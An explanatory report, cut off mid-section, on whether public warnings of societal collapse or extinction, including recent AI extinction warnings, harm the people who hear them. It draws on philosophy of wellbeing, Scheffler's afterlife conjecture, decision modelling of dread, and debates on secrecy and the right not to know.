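# Do public warnings of imminent societal collapse harm the people who hear them?

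## What counts as a warning of collapse, and why people disagree about giving one

A public warning of societal collapse is a statement, made to people who did not ask for it, that the institutions keeping them fed and safe will probably fail within their lifetimes. Some warnings also forecast the end of the human species. In 1970 the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast mass starvation. Climate scientists and activists have since given their own warnings, and researchers who build artificial intelligence have done so more recently. Defenders say the public has a right to know and cannot act on a danger it has not heard about. Critics say the warnings frighten people, leave them less willing to act and spoil years that might have been good.

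### Collapse, forecast, warning, hearer

Societal collapse is a rapid, lasting and widespread loss of the institutions that supply food, safety and order. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar working definition for climate research, which combines political fragmentation or state failure with a fast and lasting loss of capital and of the system's identity. They treat human extinction separately and define two lesser disasters by the share of the world's population that dies, 10% for "decimation" and 25% for "global catastrophe". They admit that these thresholds are partly arbitrary.

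Some people use the word differently. Jem Bendell, the professor of sustainability who wrote the *Deep Adaptation* paper, defines collapse as the uneven ending of normal life, including normal sources of pleasure, identity and meaning. (The definition appears in Dave Darby's *Is it irresponsible or ‘doomism’ to predict societal collapse?*, which Darby wrote for Lowimpact.org shortly before the COP26 climate talks of 2021.) A country could lose much of that and still have food in the shops. Two people who both expect collapse may therefore expect different things, which makes their views hard to survey.

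A catastrophe forecast gives a disaster on this scale a probability, usually a high one, within a given time. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, says a serious forecast needs a clearly defined event, a separate argument for the date, visible assumptions, and some account of which observations would change it. Many warnings fall short. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The quoted words include no number or date, and losing control of AI is not the same event as extinction.

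A public warning is a forecast of catastrophe addressed to people who did not ask for one. This excludes a scientist briefing a minister or a doctor answering a patient's question. A hearer is any member of the public whom the warning reaches, whether or not they believe it. A warning can have many hearers. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that two posts by AI researchers about human extinction drew 24 million and 40 million views within about two days in September 2026.

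### True, useful, or good for the hearer

Someone who calls a warning irresponsible may mean that it was false, that it made the disaster harder to prevent, or that it hurt the people who heard it. A warning can avoid any one of these faults and still have the other two.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued for giving prophecies of doom priority over prophecies of bliss. In his view, a prophet of doom speaks in order to prevent the disaster. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains that a forecast that turns out wrong may therefore have served its purpose, and that Jonas thought it the height of injustice to mock alarmists afterwards. But a forecast that was baseless from the start looks the same in hindsight.

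Whether a warning helps prevent a disaster is also a separate question from whether it does the hearer good. Kemp and colleagues credit the idea of nuclear winter, which scientists put forward in 1983, with galvanising public concern and efforts at disarmament. Even if they are right, we still wouldn't know how a teenager slept in 1983, or whether the worry was worth it to her. And a warning that does nothing to stop a disaster might do a hearer good if it leads him to mend a quarrel or leave a job he hates.

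Whether a warning harms its hearers thus depends on how it affects their own lives, meaning their mood, their plans, the years they have left and what they feel able to do. Only some of these harms depend on whether the forecast is true. For example, money spent on a bunker is wasted if the forecast is false, but a sleepless night is just as bad either way.

### A 5% chance that we can reduce, and a 95% chance that we cannot

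Critics often treat everyone who talks about catastrophe as one camp. Davidson and Kemp (2023), in *Climate catastrophe*, object to this and divide the camp in two. Climate doomists believe that catastrophe is close and that nothing can now stop it. Climate risk realists treat it as one possible future that people should try to avoid. (Critics coined the word "doomism", and many of the people they apply it to reject it.)

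Warnings of collapse differ in how likely they say it is and in whether they say people can change that likelihood, and the second difference may matter more to the hearer. For example, one scientist might say that there is a 5% chance of collapse by 2050 and that we can reduce it, while another might say that the chance is 95% and that we cannot. The first warning gives the hearer more reason to act. If a joint effort could halve the 5% risk, it would remove 2.5 percentage points, whereas the same effort would not reduce the 95% risk at all.

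A warning that puts the chance of collapse at 5% also gives people more reason to keep planning for ordinary life than one that puts it at 95%. At 5%, a pension or a degree keeps nearly all of its expected value because it has a 19 in 20 chance of being useful as planned, compared with 1 in 20 at 95%. The lower figure can lead to worry, which is concern about a threat that the person thinks may still be changed. The higher one can lead to hopelessness, the expectation that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. A worried person can still have efficacy, the belief that an available action works and that one can carry it out, but a person who is hopeless about a threat can't have that belief about it.

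How likely collapse is and whether the risk can be lowered are separate questions. Someone might put the risk at 95% and still think people can reduce it, or put it at 5% and think nothing can change it, as with a volcanic eruption.

*Threats, Warnings, and Assertions*, an article in the philosophy of language, treats an unconditional warning as generally a kind of assertion and a conditional one as a combination of speech acts. A speaker who says "collapse is coming" is informing people, and one who adds "unless we cut emissions" is also urging them to do something about it.

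Davidson and Kemp argue that telling people calamity is inevitable is far more likely to cause anxiety and fatalism than telling them about an uncertain risk they can act on. This is plausible, but they cite no study for that comparison. They also accept that pessimists can be useful as a check on false optimism, and suggest that pessimists could say openly that they are proceeding *as if* collapse were certain. Not everyone fits neatly into one of the two categories. Darby, for example, thinks collapse is the most likely outcome and can no longer be avoided, but in the same article recommends ways of living that might make it less likely.

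### What a hearer stands to lose and gain

| Effect on the hearer | What it consists of | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | Fear and low mood while waiting | Whether or not the disaster comes |
| Hopelessness | Expecting that no action will change the outcome | Whether or not the disaster comes |
| Abandoned plans | Giving up a degree, savings, the hope of children | Mainly if the disaster does not come |
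| Lost trust | Ignoring later warnings, sound ones included | If the date passes quietly |
| Preparation | Stores, skills, a safer place to live | If this disaster comes, or a smaller one |
| Reordered priorities | More time for what the hearer values most | Whether or not the disaster comes |
| Company | Other people who share the fear and will talk about it | Whether or not the disaster comes |
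| Collective action | Working with others to lower the risk | If people can still lower it |
| Not being deceived | Knowing what informed people really think | If the speaker is sincere and has good grounds |

The dread harm of a warning is the wellbeing a hearer loses between hearing the forecast and the forecast date. Its size depends heavily on adaptation, the return of mood towards its earlier level after bad news. A hearer who is miserable for a fortnight and then mostly forgets the warning loses little, but one who wakes at four every morning for ten years loses a great deal, even if the date passes without a collapse.

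Several of these effects come up in the argument under Darby's article. Darby lists Bendell's reasons for speaking openly, which include honesty, helping one another cope, preparing for the worst and working out how to help the people collapse hits hardest. One reader answered that a dear friend had become depressed and hopeless through reading Bendell. Another feared a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people who accept collapse as inevitable put all their resources into adapting and none into prevention. Darby replied that fear, and even depression, can motivate people. This exchange settles little, because a stranger's report about a friend cannot show what the reading caused, and the worry about resources is mainly about prevention. Hearers would, however, suffer along with everyone else if that worry came true.

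Issues & Insights' editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) illustrates the concern about lost trust. Published three days after the AI warnings of September 2026 began, it set one of them beside Ehrlich's forecast of starvation and a climate warning that it attributed to Greta Thunberg. The editors said they would be concerned if they had not heard countless such predictions before. They may never have been receptive, so the editorial does not prove that past failures made anyone less willing to listen to the new warning, but it does show how easily people can cite those failures as a reason not to listen. It also shows how a warning's wording can change when others repeat it. The researcher Jacob Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The line at the head of the editorial states that AI "can" kill us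 all by then, and does not mention the people who believe it. Davila Montenegro worries that a conditional statement will turn into a deadline in this way as people repeat it.

### Worse off than whom?

A warning harmed someone if her life went worse than it would have gone over the same years had she not heard it. It is tempting, but wrong, to use her mood the day before the warning as the baseline.

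In that second life, the person may still hear the forecast from another source. Suppose a woman of thirty hears in 2026 that collapse will probably come by 2040. If the speaker had kept quiet, she might have come across a cruder version of the same forecast in 2028, alone on her phone. The speaker would then be responsible for two extra years of dread, minus whatever she gained from two more years of notice and a better explanation. If she would never have heard the forecast otherwise, the speaker is responsible for fourteen years of dread.

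Under the counterfactual comparative account of harm, something harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* illustrates a well-known problem with this account. A man chokes a philosopher, but would have dismembered him if he had not been using anger management techniques. The account implies that the choking did no harm, since the alternative was worse. Immerman instead compares the act with the agent doing nothing at all. By that standard, a campaigner who tones down "we will all be dead by 2035" would have to compare the milder warning with silence, and could not claim to have harmed nobody merely because the first draft would have hurt more.

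If one speaker stays silent, the others will still give warnings, so each speaker can say, often truthfully, that the hearer would have found out anyway. That may fairly excuse an individual, but it doesn't defend warnings in general, because if every speaker stopped, far fewer people would be left to break the news. Whether one scientist should post is therefore a separate question from whether the whole practice does harm, and the answers can differ.

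In October 2025, nearly a year before the AI warnings of September 2026, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, and that 85% of people in the same survey who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Ticking "somewhat likely" is easy, and people who do so may not worry about it much. But many people who hear a new warning evidently had the idea already, and the warning makes it seem more vivid, closer, or more respectable.

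### Silence, disclosure, and disclosure with care

Some people think nobody should issue a warning that the public can't act on. The policy researcher Geoffrey Sommer defended this view for the case of an unstoppable asteroid. Others want full disclosure. Lawrence (2020), in *Why Isn’t Everybody Panicking?*, argues that climate scientists who keep quiet about the worst cases may be failing in a moral duty, but grants that frightened people may become fatalistic. A third group would warn people but set conditions on how. Davila Montenegro wants editors to keep words like "could" in headlines and to state near the top of an article whether an alarming claim comes from an experiment, an expert's guess or a hypothetical scenario.

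Jonas held more than one of these views. Dinneen quotes his remark that "the good lie must do service" where people cannot bear the truth, and also his better hope that the grim truth might inspire the many as well as the few.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Lawrence's case for warning people assumes that alarm can still change policy, so it would be much weaker for a disaster that no policy could affect. The case for silence loses most of its force if people adapt within weeks, because it depends on dread being severe and lasting. Evidence could not settle the whole dispute, because some people want to know regardless of what it does to them, while others practise deliberate ignorance, choosing not to learn something relevant to themselves even though they could learn it without effort or expense.

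### What evidence there is

Psychologists run experiments on fear appeals (messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat) and measure what readers feel or intend soon afterwards. Pollsters ask people whether they expect disaster and how they are doing. Doctors have long experience of telling patients they will probably die soon. Historians and sociologists have studied what people did after false missile alerts, failed prophecies and official reassurances that turned out to be wrong. Therapists, journalists and people who heard such warnings have also reported individual cases.

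To settle whether these warnings cause harm, researchers would have to persuade a random half of several thousand people that society will collapse by 2040, then follow everyone for ten years. Nobody has done this. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a treatment suspected of causing despair and leading people to abandon their plans, especially if the researchers did not believe the forecast themselves. If they then told participants the truth, as researchers who deceive people normally must, they would end the treatment. Researchers also cannot control who believes the warning. They can randomly assign people an article to read, but some readers will dismiss it, and those who take it seriously will differ from the rest in ways that are not random. Over ten years, many people in the comparison group would also come to expect collapse from reading the news.

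## When knowing would make the rest of a life better or worse

In 2003 Geoffrey Sommer, of the Rand Corporation, a policy research institute in California, said that if an extinction-level asteroid impact was inevitable, "ignorance for the populace is bliss". According to The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'*, he reasoned that if nobody could intercept the asteroid or move people out of its way in time, nothing could reduce the harm from the impact. A warning would only add to the harm, because the public and policymakers would overreact in the time they had left.

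Sommer's conclusion depends on three premises: people can do nothing about the impact, warning them does harm, and only outcomes matter. Anyone who accepts all three should favour silence.

### An asteroid that nobody can stop

A case in which we are helpless could really arise. In *Heaven Can't Wait*, a philosopher's critique of planetary defence policy, Marks (2015) points out that we might have only nine months' notice of a comet from the outer solar system. An astronomer told Congress in 2013 that it would take two to four years just to launch something at such a comet. But Marks adds that we would be helpless largely because nobody had built defences in advance. A government that never mentioned comets because nobody could stop one would help to keep it that way. Sommer's argument is therefore at most a reason to keep quiet about a particular comet already on its way, not about comets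 in general.

Someone also has to know that the impact is inevitable. When astronomers discovered the asteroid Apophis in 2004, they gave it a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2029, and later reduced that chance to almost zero. Secrecy would hide such a calculation from most of the people who could find a mistake in it. The future of a society is also harder to forecast than an orbit.

Sommer (2004), a doctoral dissertation on the asteroid and comet hazard, emphasizes the social costs of false alarms and criticizes analysts for often treating uncertain costs as if they did not exist. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to ignoring the harm secrecy could do. A secret that thousands of astronomers could discover would probably leak, and people would then hear the news from strangers and learn that their government had lied. The dissertation proposes reassuring the public by demonstrating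 that we can deflect an asteroid, which is much better than silence where possible.

Work at Rand has relied on the premise that only outcomes count. Solomon (1995), in *Warnings*, tells readers to warn people only if the warning is likely to do more good than harm. For example, a label warning that a knife is sharp adds little because most adults know that, but a warning that aluminium dust can explode would tell most people something new. People who believe in a right to the truth will reject this test, or at least consider it incomplete. Those who accept it must still decide which outcomes to count, and the word "bliss" suggests counting how people feel.

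### What one hearer gains or loses

Suppose a woman hears that society will probably collapse in ten years, and believes it. Her gain from hearing, compared with living through the same years unwarned, depends on four things:

- p, the chance that the disaster happens
- B, the benefit of having changed her plans if it does
- M, the loss from having changed her plans if it does not
- D, the dread cost, which she pays in both cases

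All except p are in years of good life, so a year that she enjoys half as much as usual counts as half a year lost. She collects B only if the disaster comes and loses M only if it doesn't, which gives:

gain = pB − (1 − p)M − D

At the break-even probability her gain is zero. Multiplying out gives pB − M + pM − D = 0, so p(B + M) = D + M, and therefore:

break-even p = (D + M) / (B + M)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she cuts her working hours and moves to be near her children. If collapse comes, having had those years with them is worth two years of good life to her (B = 2). If it doesn't, she loses half a year to a smaller pension and a stalled career (M = 0.5). She also loses 0.2 years to dread in the first year, and that loss halves each year after, for a total of about 0.4 (D = 0.4). Her break-even probability is 0.9 / 2.5, or 0.36.

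| Illustrative case | Benefit, pB | Loss, (1 − p)M | Dread, D | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| p = 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.60 |
| She hears 0.6, but the truth is 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.65 |
| p = 0.6, and the dread never fades | 1.20 | 0.20 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| p = 1, and she can gain nothing (B = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

Once she has heard the warning, she suffers the dread whatever she does, so she should change her plans whenever pB is larger than (1 − p)M, which with these numbers means whenever p is above 0.2. At p = 0.3, changing her plans would gain her 0.25 years, but the dread would take away 0.4 years, so she would be right to change them and still be worse off for having heard. Showing that people acted sensibly on a warning is therefore not enough to justify it.

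Exaggeration does a separate harm by leading her to change plans she should keep. If the true chance is 0.1, an accurate warning would harm her only through dread, and probably less of it, since 0.1 is less frightening than 0.6. If she believes the chance is 0.6, she changes her plans and loses another 0.25 years. Playing the danger down can be worse. If she hears 0.1 when the truth is 0.6, she keeps her plans and misses a change that would have been worth a full year. Understatement does more harm in this example because B is set at four times M. For a woman of twenty who gives up the idea of having children because of a warning, M might be much larger than B.

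The result depends heavily on how long the dread lasts. If it stayed at 0.2 for all ten years, D would be 2 and the break-even probability would be 1, so she would be no better off knowing even if the disaster were certain. If the dread vanished within weeks, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.2. The best evidence on which is closer to the truth comes from patients who have received a grim prognosis.

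Nobody has measured B, M or D for a warning of collapse, and they are not really independent. Dread may rise with p, and it may ease once she has done something about the danger. The model is useful mainly for showing what someone must believe to think a given warning was good or bad for its hearers.

### Is there ever nothing to gain?

Sommer's case is the bottom row of the table. The disaster is certain, so M drops out, and if B is zero, the warning brings only dread. But Sommer thought a warning would be useless because nobody could reduce the harm from the impact, which doesn't mean that nobody could use the time before it.

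A man who has not spoken to his brother for six years might call him. Someone who has put off learning the cello until retirement could start now, and a couple working double shifts to pay off a mortgage could stop. These changes would not affect the asteroid, but if the disaster is certain, the hearer is better off knowing whenever they benefit him more than the dread harms him. With nine months' notice, that harm is limited. If dread spoiled a fifth of his remaining time, he would lose about eight weeks of good life. If it spoiled half, he would lose four and a half months, and calling his brother might not make up for that.

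B also depends on who else hears. A woman who learns of the asteroid in confidence can fly to see her sister. If everyone learns of it on the same morning, there may be no pilots at work to fly her there. A public warning gives every hearer the same reason to stop working, and most postponed wishes rely on other people's work. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, raises the possibility that almost everyone would leave work, the economy would collapse and people would become violent in order to survive. He sets it aside as philosophically uninteresting, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to give a warning. This risk is a better argument for Sommer's policy than the claim that people would have no use for the news.

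B is probably close to zero for some people, such as a small child or someone who already lives as she would if she had a year left. It is also small when people get only a few minutes' notice. But for most adults with months or years left, it is hard to believe that B is exactly zero. Sommer's argument works only if B is no greater than the dread and disorder that a warning would cause.

### When many hearers act

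The model includes only what one hearer gains by changing her own plans. If people can still lower the risk, a warning may also lead many of them to vote, campaign or change jobs. Each person's effect is tiny, but together they might help everybody, including people who never heard the warning.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a warning reaches a million people in a country of sixty million, and that each hearer loses 0.15 years of good life, as in the p = 0.3 case. Together the hearers lose 150,000 years. If every inhabitant would lose twenty years in the disaster, the country would lose 1.2 billion. The warning then saves as many years on average as it takes away if the hearers lower the chance of disaster by 0.0125 percentage points.

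At that point the hearers themselves are still worse off, because each has lost 55 days and got back about 22 hours. To recover their own losses, they would have to lower the risk sixty times as much, by three quarters of a percentage point. Between those two reductions in risk, the warning benefits the public but harms the people who hear it. Each hearer would be better off if somebody else had received the warning and done the worrying.

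### A happy life with a false belief in it

So far, this report has treated a warning as good for a hearer only because of what she does with it. Some philosophers think that knowing the truth can be good for her even if she does nothing. Whether they are right depends on what is ultimately good for a person, which philosophers call wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides the usual theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

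Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, a woman who spends her last ten years cheerfully expecting thirty more is no worse off for being mistaken, so long as she never finds out. A hedonist could still favor telling her, because the years she could have spent near her children would have been pleasant too. Either way, the hedonist counts only the four terms of the model.

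The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone connected to it would feel that she was writing a great poem, or loving someone who loved her in return, and would not remember plugging herself in. If only feelings matter, she should accept a lifetime of this. Most people say they wouldn't, and for decades many philosophers thought this refuted hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports two studies in which 84% and 71% of participants preferred reality.

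The refusals are weaker evidence than they look. In the study where 84% refused, about a third of those who refused had ignored part of the set-up, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that the best explanation for refusing is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. In a reversed version of the story, where people learn that they have been living in a machine all along and may now leave it, most people no longer choose reality.

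The reversed story is closer to a warning of collapse. If the forecast is right, someone who hasn't been warned is already living in a pleasant illusion, and the speaker proposes to take her out of it. But her illusion is very small compared with Nozick's. Her children, friends and work are real, and she is wrong only about how long it will all last. Even someone who would never enter the machine might think that such a small mistake does her little harm.

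On desire theories, a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that she must actually get it, not merely feel that she has. Keeping the truth about her future from her makes her life worse if she wants to know it, however content she is, and telling her makes it worse if she would rather not know. So a desire theorist can't say whether a public warning is good for its hearers without asking what they want, and some of them will want opposite things. Nozick's experience machine raises the same difficulty, because a minority would like to plug in, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on a desire theory these people would be better off inside. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions the usual view that the machine is a problem only for hedonists.

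Many people want things that depend on the long future, such as for their grandchildren to grow old. Collapse would frustrate that desire whether or not anybody announced it. It is not unusual to care about facts one will never experience. *After the Meteor Strike*, in the London Review of Books, gives the example of wanting a lover who is really faithful and not just good at hiding affairs. A true warning at least lets people turn to desires that can still be fulfilled.

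Objective-list theories hold that some things make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Happier Lives Institute includes knowledge among the classic items, along with friendship, success, virtuous behaviour and health. On this view, the deceived woman lacks something that a warning would give her. We could add a term K to the model for the value of knowing in itself. At p = 0.3, K would have to be worth more than 0.15 years of good life, about eight weeks, for the warning to be good for her overall. It isn't absurd to value knowledge that much, but health and friendship are on the same list, and years of dread could damage both.

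Only a warning with good grounds can provide K. If someone comes to believe in a collapse that is not coming, then on an objective list theory the false belief itself makes her life worse, in addition to the dread.

### If what we do needs a future

Believing a warning may do harm beyond causing dread. In *The Afterlife* (2012), a pair of lectures, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that the belief would make much of what we do pointless. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death.

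Scheffler asks how you would react if you learned that you would live out a normal life, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks most of us would be deeply dismayed and would stop caring about many of the things we now work at. A cancer researcher, for instance, would have little reason to continue, because any cure would help people only briefly. People already work on projects they don't expect to see finished, so their own death wouldn't explain this loss of interest.

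Part of the horror in this story comes from picturing the people we love dying young. To remove it, Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for over twenty-five years. Nobody dies early, but humanity will end when the people now alive die. Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. Science and political reform would suffer most obviously, because their benefits lie in the future. Art might suffer because it would soon have no audience, and traditions because nobody would inherit them. James's characters even lose interest in sex, and Scheffler thinks food, music and nature might give less pleasure too.

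If the conjecture is right, believing in extinction lowers the hearer's wellbeing, and the effect may not fade as a shock does. Scheffler considers the objection that the harm comes only from a sudden change of expectations, so people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would be as calm about it as we are about dying. He finds this hard to believe and thinks they would lack confidence in their activities from the start.

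How much a warning harms people depends heavily on whether believing it destroys the value of these activities or only reveals that the value has gone. Scheffler separates the claim that things would matter less *to us* if we stopped believing in a future from the claim that they really are less valuable if there is no future. If only the first claim is true, the warning does the damage, and a researcher who never hears it keeps a life she finds worthwhile. If the second is true, her work had lost much of its value before anyone told her, and without a warning she could spend her last ten years on a cure that will arrive too late.

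Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being to show that most of us accept the second claim as well. The being could restore our sense of purpose either by giving humanity its future back or by giving us a drug that made us falsely believe in one. Scheffler expects us to think the drug much worse. Sommer's policy amounts to leaving everyone on the drug. But Sommer's asteroid is certain to hit, so humanity can't get its future back, and the choice is between the drug and knowing. Someone could think the drug much worse than a real future and still prefer it to despair.

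A few things would still matter in Scheffler's doomed world. People would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would probably matter as much as ever, perhaps more. Games would also keep their point, because the reason to build a hotel in Monopoly exists only within the game, although Scheffler doubts that people would go on enjoying them.

Several critics reply that people would be wrong to despair, even if Scheffler is right that they would. Susan Wolf argues that the news would be unsettling at first but that people should eventually "snap out of it", since they could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help one another (summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*). Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, also argues that value and meaning might survive in both of Scheffler's scenarios.

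The philosopher Mark Johnston raises a logical problem in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*. Humanity will end one day, so if human lives can have value only when later people also have valuable lives, the last generation's lives will have none. Neither will the lives of the generation before, and so on back to the beginning. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays each investor with the next one's money. Since it is absurd to think that no human life has ever had value, some goods must have value on their own, and Johnston's list includes eating, conversation, music and raising children. This refutes the claim that everything depends on a future, but not Scheffler's conjecture that *many* activities do.

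Johnston still thinks most of us would be wise to forget that humanity will end, because the thought can demoralise us to no purpose. This resembles Sommer's view, but Johnston is mainly discussing an end that may be very far off. And if despair is a mistake, as he argues, one could also try to talk people out of it.

Timmerman adds that most people's projects are not aimed at future generations. An artist carves an ice sculpture for a single evening, knowing that it will melt by dawn. If she learns halfway through that humanity has become infertile, her guests will enjoy it just as much, and Timmerman thinks she would be misguided to value it less. Timmerman also argues that people can be right to grieve even when they are better off. A family that has prepared for years to visit the Louvre finds that it burned down the night before. They spend the week on bicycle tours and visits to palaces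 instead, and have a better holiday than the one they planned, though they are still right to be sad about the Louvre. A hearer's grief therefore does not by itself show that a warning made her life worse. But Timmerman simply assumes that in the doomed world people go on meeting their obligations and society holds together, while a hearer who believes a warning of societal collapse expects the opposite.

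Collapse also differs from Scheffler's cases because it leaves survivors. A vaccine or a body of songs might outlast the institutions that produced it, so a person who expects collapse has less reason to give up on such things than one who expects extinction. How much this consoles her may depend on why she cared about them. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that our attachment to humanity explains Scheffler's reaction better than any wish to contribute to its future. If so, a retired man with no projects could find the news as hard to bear as a cancer researcher would.

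Scheffler admits that all of this is guesswork about how people would behave. The nearest thing to a test comes from an online game. Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, analysed the records of 81,174 players in an eleven-week trial of ArcheAge, a fantasy game whose makers deleted every character and possession when the trial closed. As the end approached, players largely stopped completing quests and improving their characters. They also sent each other more messages and formed more groups, and their chat became slightly more cheerful. Killings of other players became more common, but only 334 people killed anyone in the last two weeks.

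These players were only losing a character in a game, and they could play something else. It was sensible to give up on self-improvement then, so their doing so supports Scheffler only on projects whose benefits come later. The records contain no sign of the wider loss of enjoyment that James imagined. Instead, the players had more company, as does someone who telephones a brother after six years.

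## The duty to tell and the right not to know

Measuring how a warning affects people's moods would not settle whether the speaker should have given it, which is a question about what people owe each other. A woman might agree that a warning spoiled her last ten years and still think the speaker was right to give it, because the news concerned her own life. Her neighbour might benefit from the same warning and still resent the stranger for telling him something he had not asked to know.

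### Lies, secrets and waiting for the question

Suppose a scientist privately expects society to collapse by 2040. If she tells a reporter that she doesn't, intending to be believed, she lies. If she blocks the release of a report that contains her forecast, she withholds it. If she publishes the figures in a journal without drawing attention to them, she merely doesn't volunteer them. She might also keep the forecast to herself until someone asks, and then answer in full.

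Immanuel Kant's arguments against deception apply to lies and very little else. In a 1797 essay, he argued that we may not lie even to a murderer who asks where our friend is hiding, because lies weaken the trust on which all agreements rest. He had also argued that the victim of a false promise cannot possibly agree to how the liar is using him. He treated silence differently, telling the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn in a 1766 letter that he firmly believed many things he would never have the courage to say, but that he would never say anything he did not believe.

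In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok starts from a presumption against every lie, which the liar can overcome only with reasons that reasonable people, including the deceived, would accept in public. Her later book *Secrets* has no such presumption against secrecy in general, since everyone needs some of it, but she is much more suspicious when those who keep a secret hold power over the people it affects. This suspicion applies to a government that hides a forecast, but hardly to a scientist who publishes one only in a journal.

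Large-scale secrecy tends to lead to lying. Sommer's plan for an unstoppable asteroid begins with silence, but sooner or later a journalist will ask whether astronomers have found anything, and whoever answers will have to lie to keep the secret.

Doctors often compromise by giving a prognosis only to patients who ask. In KevinMD's *The collusion in discussing prognosis with cancer patients* (2026), a clinician argues that "they didn't ask" sounds like a principle but serves to protect the doctor. The clinician says most patients don't ask because they sense that the doctor would rather talk about the treatment plan. Members of the public also can't ask about a forecast of collapse they have never heard of.

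Neither Kant's arguments nor Bok's establish a duty to warn the public. Someone who thinks scientists have such a duty needs another premise. One is a duty to rescue, but that makes consequences relevant again, since nobody has a duty to attempt a rescue that only makes things worse. Another is a duty that comes with the scientist's job. If the public pays her to look out for danger, she breaks an understanding by staying silent, which a private blogger would not.

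### Sidgwick's secret morality

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that it may be right to do, and to recommend privately, what it would be wrong to advocate in public. He added that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. He was writing about exceptions to moral rules, which a few careful people might use well and many others would abuse, but his argument extends easily to frightening facts. Elsewhere in the book, he observed that most people would readily lie to an invalid to hide news that might cause a dangerous shock.

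The usual objection is that a policy is wrong if it works only when the people it affects don't know about it. Kant proposed a similar test for actions that affect other people's rights, and Bernard Williams mocked Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors.

The objection also has practical force. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that astronomers have found an unstoppable comet. If they would announce it, people who hear no announcement can put the risk close to zero. But if everyone knows that astronomers would keep quiet, hearing nothing gives people no reason to lower their estimate from one in a thousand. The policy would spare people dread in the rare year with a comet, but deprive them of some reassurance in every other year. It could avoid that loss only if nobody knew about the policy, which Sommer described to newspapers.

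Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in 2010. For someone who judges actions only by their results, a policy is not necessarily wrong just because it would fail if it became public. That seems right, but such a person would still have to count the results of the policy being discovered.

Staying silent would also pass the test in some cases. A patient can tell her doctor in advance that she doesn't want to hear bad news, and the doctor who then says nothing is following her instructions. The public could in principle vote for the same arrangement, at least for disasters that nobody can prevent.

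### The autonomy argument

The strongest complaint against concealment is that it takes decisions away from the person who has to live with them. *The relative importance of undesirable truths* (Bortolotti, 2012) quotes at length the ethicists John Harris and Kirsty Keywood, who argue that someone who has only five years left but expects twenty-five will have the wrong priorities, and some of her plans will be self-defeating. KevinMD compares concealment to handing people a ballot with the candidates' names blacked out. A woman of forty-eight who pays into a pension that will never pay out is in much the same position, if others know this and have hidden it from her. She can object to the concealment without showing that she would have been happier knowing.

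Bortolotti thinks Harris and Keywood overstate the point. People often make rational plans without knowing when they will die. To run their own lives, on this view, they need to know what they themselves believe and want. Suppose Gina plans to have children, unaware that she is infertile. Her plan may fail, but it is still hers. It would hardly be hers if she planned to have children only because her neighbours kept asking when she would, and had never noticed that she didn't want any. A forecast of collapse is like the news about infertility. It bears on whether a plan will work, but a person who lacks it can still run her own life.

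This is a good reply to Harris and Keywood, but it does little to justify hiding a forecast, because Bortolotti is defending people who choose not to know. The woman with the pension made no such choice, and even if she remains the author of her life, somebody else has decided what she may take into account.

The autonomy argument has two limits. It rules out hiding the forecast, but a scientist can satisfy it by publishing the forecast where anyone can find it, without sending it to every phone in the country. It also depends on the forecast being sound. If a speaker announces a 60% chance of collapse when the evidence supports 10%, people who plan around the false figure are no freer than people who have no figure.

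### Francis, George and a right not to know

Philosophers developed the idea of a right not to know largely in arguments about genetic tests. According to Conway Hall (2015), the bioethicist Ruth Chadwick in 1997 saw a right to *know* one's own genome as relatively unproblematic because it follows from self-determination. Takala (1999), in *The Right to Genetic Ignorance Confirmed*, calls that right self-evident and argues that a liberal society should also recognise a right to remain ignorant.

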